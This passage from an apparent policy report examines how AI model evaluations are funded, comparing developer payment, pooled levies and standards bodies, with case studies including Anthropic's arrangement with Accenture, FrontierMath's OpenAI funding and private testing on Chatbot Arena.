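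Sellers value those votes. The TPC's list of benefits for prospective members begins with influence over which benchmarks it develops and how they change. The TPC also warns companies against planning products without knowing how the tests will measure them. MLCommons charges large and small companies different dues, but a small company still has fewer engineers to send to working groups. It may have a vote but join the discussion only after larger members have written the draft.

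Agreement also takes time. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. If AI time horizons doubled every four months over those three years, models could do tasks about 500 times as long by the end. Industry consortia can move faster, and MLPerf publishes new rounds of results roughly every six months. But even the TPC has an eight-step process for its most demanding benchmarks, with a formal review and a mail ballot near the end.

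Neglect of dangerous capabilities is the more serious problem. A bank gains from learning that a model misreads loan files. It gains much less from learning that the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the stranger's victims would bear almost all the harm. A company that depends on selling evaluations will therefore find more customers for tests of useful work than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

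Paying members do support some safety work. MLCommons produces AILuminate, a benchmark that mainly tests whether chatbots respond safely to requests involving hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons. Its working group is open to non-members. AILuminate meets a commercial need, since businesses don't want their chatbots to give customers dangerous advice. But a test for dangerous capabilities has to measure how much a model could help a determined expert who had got past its safeguards, and few businesses need to know that.

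Users will pay to learn about a danger when they would have to pay for the harm it causes. American insurers helped fund what became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they had to pay for fires started by faulty electrical equipment. AI insurers might fund tests for costly software failures or cyberattacks. They are less likely to pay for tests of catastrophic risks, since the losses could exceed what any insurer can cover.

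A government can also ask a member-funded body to take up a neglected hazard. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reviewed more than 100 injuries from grill brushes, some of which needed surgery because people had swallowed loose wires. It asked ASTM to consider setting up a group on the subject, and ASTM did. The agency supplied the evidence, and ASTM's members could supply the technical knowledge. This arrangement might work for AI too, but the agency had injuries to cite, whereas AI testers would like to find dangerous capabilities before anyone gets hurt.

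### When private standards become public rules

Selling standards is much harder to defend when people need them to understand the law. European product laws often state a general requirement and leave the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from private standards bodies. If a company follows a harmonised standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. It can try to prove compliance another way, but that is usually riskier and more expensive.

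In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel, which can cause skin allergies. The Commission refused because free access could harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On March 5, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects and that the public interest in seeing them outweighed the reasons for refusal.

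The judgment was about access to documents on request, and it didn't abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to post them all online. But it threatened income that standards bodies depend on, and in December 2024 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, went to court over the Commission's release of standards that contained their material.

American standards bodies have the same problem. Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* recounts that Public.Resource.Org had already won a case against ASTM over free, non-commercial posting of standards that laws refer to. In April 2026 another appeals court refused, in a preliminary decision, to stop UpCodes, a for-profit company, from posting ASTM standards that had become law through building codes (U.S. Copyright Office, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, 2026). The judges thought UpCodes would probably win. They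 accepted that the public could suffer if ASTM lost so much money that it stopped updating its standards, but they didn't know how much of its revenue came from standards used in law.

ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten disputed standards with newer versions. UpCodes posts a new version only when a law adopts it, so ASTM could still sell the current versions. Frequent updates may protect some of ASTM's income, but they leave a gap between the best available standard and the one the law requires.

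Together, the rulings suggest that a government shouldn't expect document sales to pay for rules it makes binding. If a private body writes such rules, the public will want to read them for free, and somebody will have to replace the lost revenue. An AI testing body could reduce the problem by publishing its methods and charging for scoring or certification, as the TPC does by giving away its specifications and charging a filing fee.

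The standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, have run into a different problem. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance." It draws on interviews with 23 European organizations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defense company Helsing. Companies like these need to know what a standard will require before they can design a product to meet it.

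In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These included a request that a small group of experts already working on the standards finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must review each standard after publication, and that companies get the presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has listed it.

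A small drafting group can work faster, but it gives fewer people a say in a process that outsiders already found hard to follow. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, before the first drafts went out for public comment, people needed access to committee meetings to get a clear picture, or had to piece one together from minutes and draft schedules. Its author built a free website to track the drafts. Another critic questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the AI committee, and complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions.

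In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. It had no way to make the volunteers writing them agree by any deadline it set. It had more control over its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted at its request in about ten months. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to evaluate their most advanced models for severe risks, and they pay most of the cost.

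## The view that AI developers should pay, directly or through a common fund

Many researchers conclude that AI developers should pay for hard tests because they create many of the risks the tests are meant to detect, and they profit from the models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an argument from the economist Steven Shavell. A company that does something risky usually knows more about the risk than anyone else, but it may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making the company pay for testing corrects this and spares users and taxpayers the cost.

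Industries have sometimes paid for their own inspections without a law requiring it. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices, according to Tech Policy Press. The boiler owners had one advantage over AI developers, which was that a qualified technician could already recognize a dangerous boiler.

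A developer can pick an evaluator and pay it directly, an arrangement called developer-pays. The alternative is a pooled levy, in which developers pay a charge into a common fund that picks and pays the evaluators, so that no developer decides who gets its money.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

In the largest known example of direct payment, Anthropic said on September 18, 2026, that it would bring in evaluators from Accenture, a global consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. Its staff will be embedded at Anthropic, so they can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and question the people who make them. They will also try to get past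 the models' safeguards and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends.

Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) calls the sums commitments, but Anthropic says only that the companies "expect" to invest them. If they do, each will spend about $200 million a year, roughly 18 times CAISI's current budget. Some of the money will presumably go to hiring and training evaluators whom Accenture can also send to other clients. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, so investors apparently expect evaluation to be a good business.

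Accenture already had a lot of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that no other organization uses Claude Code on a larger scale. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so an alarming finding about Claude could reduce its sales.

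The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the announcement, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet the letter's condition about other business with the company being evaluated. Anthropic's own conditions are easier to meet. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $200 million, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion, and it could afford to lose the contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could. Accenture has a larger interest in Claude's success, which a limit on financial dependence may not cover.

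According to Stanciuc, Anthropic thinks the money for independent evaluations should come from pooled or government sources, and it is paying directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation."

### What direct payment buys

Speed is the best argument for developers paying evaluators directly. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. NIST prepares its budget requests about 16 months before the money can arrive, and a developer might release eight models in that time. By contrast, a developer can sign a contract with an evaluator as soon as they agree on terms.

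Developers can also pay more than anyone else currently does. Anthropic alone expects to invest nearly three times as much each year as METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

The need for access to unreleased models is a weaker argument for making developers pay. Developers control that access and a foundation has to ask for it, but a developer can also grant it to evaluators whom someone else pays. Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and METR takes no money from AI companies.

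Direct payment can also produce tests that other people use. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, which has helped outsiders follow the progress of every leading model. Under the arrangement with Accenture, by contrast, evaluators will study one company's models and safeguards, often using confidential information. The announcement doesn't commit either company to building a test that others can run, so Anthropic could spend its whole $1 billion without adding a hard public evaluation.

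The main objection is that a company choosing its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another, so each agency had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the grades, and many top-rated securities lost most of their value when house prices fell.

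Enron's collapse is a closer match for the Accenture case, because the auditor's conflict of interest came from other business with its client. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was also earning millions from the company in consulting fees, and Tech Policy Press recounts that the firm ignored signs of fraud. (Accenture was once Arthur Andersen's sister firm, Andersen Consulting, but the two had separated before Enron failed.) These cases were chosen because they went badly. A field trial with pollution auditors in India gives better evidence that the method of payment matters.

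### How money would move through a levy

A common fund would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan, built around a "fund administrator."

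| | AI Assessment Fund | Clearinghouse | Fund administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed in | Tech Policy Press | Federation of American Scientists | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps with donors | AI companies that opt in | AI developers, and later businesses that use AI |
| Compulsory? | No | No | Yes |
| Who runs it | An independent nonprofit | A federal clearinghouse | A separately governed unit of an oversight body |
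| Who picks the evaluator | The fund | The clearinghouse | The administrator, with an independent committee |

Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require developers to pay a fee before releasing a model. The fee would depend on how much evaluation work a developer is likely to create, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how much it changes them and how hard they are to assess. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, and independent auditors would check the accounts every year.

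The administrator then invites bids. Only evaluators that the oversight body has approved for this kind of work can bid, and each submits a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it will need. A committee rules out bidders that lack the skills or security before it compares prices. If several remain, the committee can choose among them competitively or by rotation. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or isn't qualified, but it can't pick a replacement.

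The evaluator is paid in stages, for example after it collects data, hands over its evidence and submits the final assessment. To be paid, it must use certified staff and either follow its plan or explain any changes to it. It earns the same amount whether it finds many failures or none. The administrator never needs to see the findings, which makes it harder for anyone to withhold payment over an unwelcome result.

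The levy would also deal with a problem Bak-Coleman raised, that evaluators may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back, because the company would no longer do the inviting. Evaluators would want to please the committee instead, so the plan would base future assignments partly on quality reviews to encourage good work. That is an improvement, provided the reviewers can recognize good work in a field with few agreed methods.

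Money wouldn't be enough without legal powers, because a developer could pay its fee and still refuse to show the evaluator anything useful. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on access disputes and let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company therefore couldn't pass by withholding information. The two voluntary plans would need developers to accept similar terms in a contract.

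Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed the clearinghouse partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. They would therefore have private auditors do the technical work under government supervision. But a federal clearinghouse would itself be open to political pressure unless Congress found a way to protect it.

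### Fees for audits, drug reviews and pollution research

All three plans draw on existing systems in which an industry pays for scrutiny. These systems have worked for decades, though two of the best known collect money for something narrower than testing.

After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board charges public companies and securities brokers an annual fee, and companies that don't pay face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, approves the board's budget. This arrangement shows that a government can make an industry pay a nonprofit supervisor without deciding each payment itself. But the fee funds the supervision of auditors, and each public company still selects and pays its own auditor. The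 board is therefore a precedent for collecting a levy but is of little use in working out how a fund would assign evaluators.

Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The fees help pay for the agency's reviews of new drugs. The companies also organize and pay for the clinical trials, and the agency reviews the results. A similar system for AI would let developers run their own tests and charge them for a government review of the evidence. This would cost less than independent testing, but reviewers might miss a dangerous capability that the developer hadn't tested for.

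The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is the best model for hard public evaluations. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly. One committee oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results, and both work independently of the funders. Every carmaker and regulator can use the institute's findings, and it doesn't have to approve cars. An AI version could build tests for a shared set of dangers and publish the methods, while other organizations decided which models were safe enough to release.

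A single company can give up some control over money it has already promised, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which holds the contracts with board members. Meta can't take that money back, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta for further funding. Anthropic could use a trust to pay Accenture or a successor, which would make it harder for Anthropic to punish the evaluator halfway through a contract. The evaluator would still have reason to worry about what would happen when the money ran out.

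### What a 0.05% levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so they expected roughly $10 million to $50 million from each. They compared this with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

The same rate would raise far more money at higher levels of spending. Suppose four of the biggest companies spend a combined $740 billion in 2026, divided like this.

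| Company | Assumed capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| Total | $740 billion | $370 million |

On these assumptions, the levy on four of the world's richest companies would raise slightly more than NIST's 2026 budget for core metrology. It would raise slightly less than the $400 million a year that two other companies, Anthropic and Accenture, together expect to invest voluntarily.

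The levy would actually raise less because not all of this spending is for developing AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies buy equipment for other services. If half of the spending counted, the levy would raise $185 million. If only a tenth did, it would raise $37 million, still more than three times CAISI's current budget.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from other companies, and rent isn't capital spending, so the levy would fall on the owners of the data centers. Amazon and Microsoft would pay it on machines that their customers use to train models, though they could pass on the cost in their prices. A charge on the computing used to develop a model, whether owned or rented, would be fairer, but companies keep those figures secret and a regulator would have to check them. Either way, the fund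 would shrink if the building boom ended, even though existing models would still need testing.

### Company audits or public tests

None of the three proposals specifies how much money would go to tests that everyone can use. The AI Assessment Fund and the clearinghouse would mainly pay for assessments of individual companies. Kalkar and colleagues would divide their fund into five accounts, without saying how large each should be. The first would pay for evaluations of particular AI systems. The second would be a reserve for investigating incidents and repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The third, the only one that would do much for hard public evaluations, would support shared methods, training and new evaluators. The last two would pay for public reports and administration.

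If the fund received the full $370 million a year and spent a tenth of it on shared tests, that $37 million could maintain almost three sets of tests like the five that IFP proposed, at $12.5 million a set. The other $333 million would go to audits and running costs. If the four companies each released a model every two months, the fund could spend nearly $14 million on each of the year's 24 releases.

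A tenth is an arbitrary figure, but the comparison shows why the split matters. An audit of one release is useful mainly for that release, whereas a good test of help with biological weapons could be run on all 24 releases. The case for pooling money is therefore strongest for shared tests, but most of the detail in the proposals is about audits. Audits are still necessary because a shared test can't show whether a company protects its models from theft or ignores warnings from its staff.

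If audits and shared tests draw on the same budget, audits will probably be funded first, because they have deadlines and a company is waiting for the result. A law could reserve a minimum share for shared tests. The fund could also require evaluators to hand over the tests they write, so that the next evaluator wouldn't have to start again. Questions still in use would have to stay secret, but the fund could lend them to every evaluator it hired.

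### What American laws require

American states have begun to regulate independent AI evaluation, but most have not settled who pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues describe these measures as they stood in October 2026. By their account, none of the measures sets up a common fund, so the last column shows who would ordinarily receive the bill.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
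| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for official recognition, but makes nobody hire them | Whoever wants the evaluation |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted May 2026 | Lets the state approve up to five evaluators for companies that volunteer | Companies that take part |
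| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to have an assessment every six months | The developer |

Illinois has gone furthest, requiring audits that cover catastrophic risks and auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. No state agency licenses these auditors. If financial independence means only that auditors can't own shares in a developer or do other business with it, developers will be able to choose and pay their own auditors, much as banks chose rating agencies. A stricter reading would bar any auditor that takes the developer's money. Illinois would then need something like a common fund in place before 2028 to pay for the audits.

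California's law creates a supply of approved evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. The state's Government Operations Agency will judge the evaluators' expertise, independence and methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but it doesn't require developers to be audited either. Official recognition could still help customers and insurers find a good evaluator.

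A Connecticut bill lets companies use an approved evaluator's verification of their systems as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to pay for evaluations, but it also makes favorable results more valuable to them. Kalkar and colleagues identify the bill as HB 5222, while the Federation of American Scientists lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws that rely on AI evaluation. They may be describing different laws.

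The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators and CAISI develop methods for them. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If it expires, its supporters would have to reintroduce it and could add a levy then. A separate discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators and would override some state AI laws.

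### Objections to a common fund

Antitrust law is an obstacle to any fund that companies create by agreement. Competitors who meet to plan their testing could also exchange information about upcoming models, or agree not to hire an evaluator who had embarrassed one of them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They note that the Meridian Institute, an outside organization, initially ran a smaller fund for AI safety research this way. A compulsory levy would reduce the legal risk further, since companies would be obeying a law rather than negotiating with each other about who pays.

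Requiring developers to pay would also end the free riding that undermines voluntary funds, because no developer could drop out and leave the others to pay. The requirement could even cover dangerous-capability tests that no developer wants.

A levy might still burden small companies. A start-up with $20 million of capital spending on AI would owe only $10,000 under the 0.05% charge, but taking part in an evaluation costs much more in staff time, and a large developer can spread that cost over far more customers. Kalkar and colleagues would use a sliding scale of fees, and the Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act cover only large developers. Exempting small companies is reasonable while the most dangerous models cost a great deal to train. If a small company could one day build a model with the same abilities, the exemption would have to depend on the model's abilities rather than the company's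 size.

Small evaluators could also suffer, because a firm like Accenture can afford accreditation, secure offices and certified staff more easily than a university group can. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose grants for new entrants and requirements that vary with an evaluator's size. The four authors have an interest in this plan, since between them they work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, Humane Intelligence, Civitaas Insights and a university, and organizations like these could receive the grants. That is a reason to compare their plan with others, though the clearinghouse proposal, which has different authors, also calls for funding new entrants.

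A levy on American companies would not reach the developers of some of the models that people most want to test. An American fund couldn't easily charge a Chinese developer that posts its model online for anyone to download, even though American companies and criminals could use the model. The developer's American competitors would have to pay for testing it. They would have grounds to complain, so a government might reasonably pay for those tests from taxes.

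Capture is a harder problem, because whoever controls the fund can influence what its evaluations test for. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, to bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but developers would be shaping it before any independent administrator was in place. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both companies and evaluators from governing the fund and limit them to technical advice.

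What to test is already in dispute. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has suggested a bill to Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as a biological attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this leaves out more common harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants, and want the fund to cover AI in ordinary use too. Their plan would spread the cost across more companies. But if Congress expanded what the fund covers without charging more companies, the fund would have less money for tests of dangerous capabilities, which few other payers want to support.

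A common fund would also hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that found evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Paying evaluators through a fund wouldn't change that, though a committee could deliberately hire people from other backgrounds.

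Companies would have the most power over a voluntary fund, because a developer that disliked the clearinghouse's choice of auditor could stop paying. The clearinghouse might choose more lenient auditors to keep that developer's money. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but companies could still lobby Congress to change the terms. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug-review fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the drug industry over the fees and how quickly it will review new drugs.

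## Whether the payer changes the findings

The main reason to prefer a common fund to direct payment is the suspicion that evaluators go easy on the companies that hire them. The best evidence for this comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in India. There is much less evidence from AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years and can lose it for false reports. Even so, factories said they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000.

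Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different system for two years. Of the 473 plants in the trial, about half kept the old rules. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
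- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were suspiciously close together, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

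Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the difference doesn't seem to be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. This result is less certain than the drop in false reports, because a few very high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

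We can't tell from the trial how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the reforms together. They doubted that the parts would work well separately. Higher fees without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks without random assignment would still let auditors attract clients by being lenient. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

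Two results give clues about the effects of separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. The money had come from the central pool all along, so the bonus probably had its own effect. There was also tentative evidence that, after engineers had checked their work, audit firms became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly. If so, repeat checks can make auditors more honest even when the audited company pays them.

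The low price of the old audits is also relevant to AI. An evaluator whose budget is too small to try more than one set-up may report a low score that makes a model look safe. A common fund that paid too little could therefore get misleading results even from honest evaluators.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Moody's, a credit-rating agency, started charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970. Its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging companies. So for four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

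While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase cut the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which was worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

The comparison with Moody's rules out causes that would have affected both agencies, such as bonds becoming safer, but not some other change at S&P around the same time. However, Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

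The comparison also can't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, and investors have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean toward what a paying investor would prefer, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Changing the payer may therefore replace one bias with another. For example, a government that paid for AI tests might want its own country's models to do well, and a customer might want an excuse to ask for a lower price.

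The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers for credit ratings, arguing that this gives investors "a stronger and less biased signal" than the alternatives. Its evidence is that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This suggests that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order. But if they had raised every grade by one step, the order would have been the same and investors would have underestimated the risk.

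A customer choosing between AI models mostly needs to know how they rank. For a dangerous capability, each model's absolute level of capability matters more, because an evaluator could rank five models correctly and still wrongly report that all five were safe to release.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

The best-documented AI case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Over 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it. Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems even by email, so that none would leak to AI companies.

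On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the test became public only with this announcement. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. According to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the four earlier versions hadn't mentioned the company, and many of the problem writers didn't know about the funding.

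Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI responded to the post, saying the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the o3 launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI hadn't told them which one.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. For those, it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and solutions to anyone else.

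The held-out set wasn't finished when OpenAI announced its 25% score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

Critics pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If the company can run the test whenever it likes, it can try out many small experimental models and keep the design changes that raise the score. A competitor that has to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model can't do this.

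None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. Epoch AI was free to publish an embarrassing result, and it had approached several other funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI's money bought it better access than its competitors had and a say in when the public found out about the arrangement.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. When choosing projects, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

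Disclosure didn't end OpenAI's advantage. The benchmark's current page says OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. With so many errors, a company that could read the official solutions could more easily have told which of its model's apparent mistakes were real.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

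Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publicly ranks AI models by visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of its head-to-head contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

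Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if nobody cheats. If a developer tests N versions and their measured scores are β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary. In words, the highest score is expected to be above the average score, partly because the winner is likely to have been lucky.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a group of related models and found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions. The operators' note *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that an earlier simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point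 lead should win about 57% of its contests, compared with about 52% for an 11-point lead.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how much the scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, whereas a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies about 5. Arena simulated identical models, whose scores differ only by luck. Real versions also differ in quality, so the developer's choice partly reflects a real improvement. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model.

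Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was normal statistical noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

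Arena's better answer is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release. Adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 removes roughly half of the advantage from luck. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately.

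Arena didn't accept the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those from private tests. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped over the cherry-picking. He also thought the hidden scores would be useful to the public because they would show how well companies are doing at building good models.

Developers get both votes and visitors' questions from these contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

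Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this interest. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private tests on the main leaderboard came from their own experiments.

The study's data end in April 2025, and Arena began selling evaluations that September. So the distortion, whatever its size, came from the terms on which developers could test for free, not from their buying tests from Arena. The study is therefore weak evidence about payment, but good evidence that a new payer wouldn't be enough to make a ranking fair.

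### Four channels of influence

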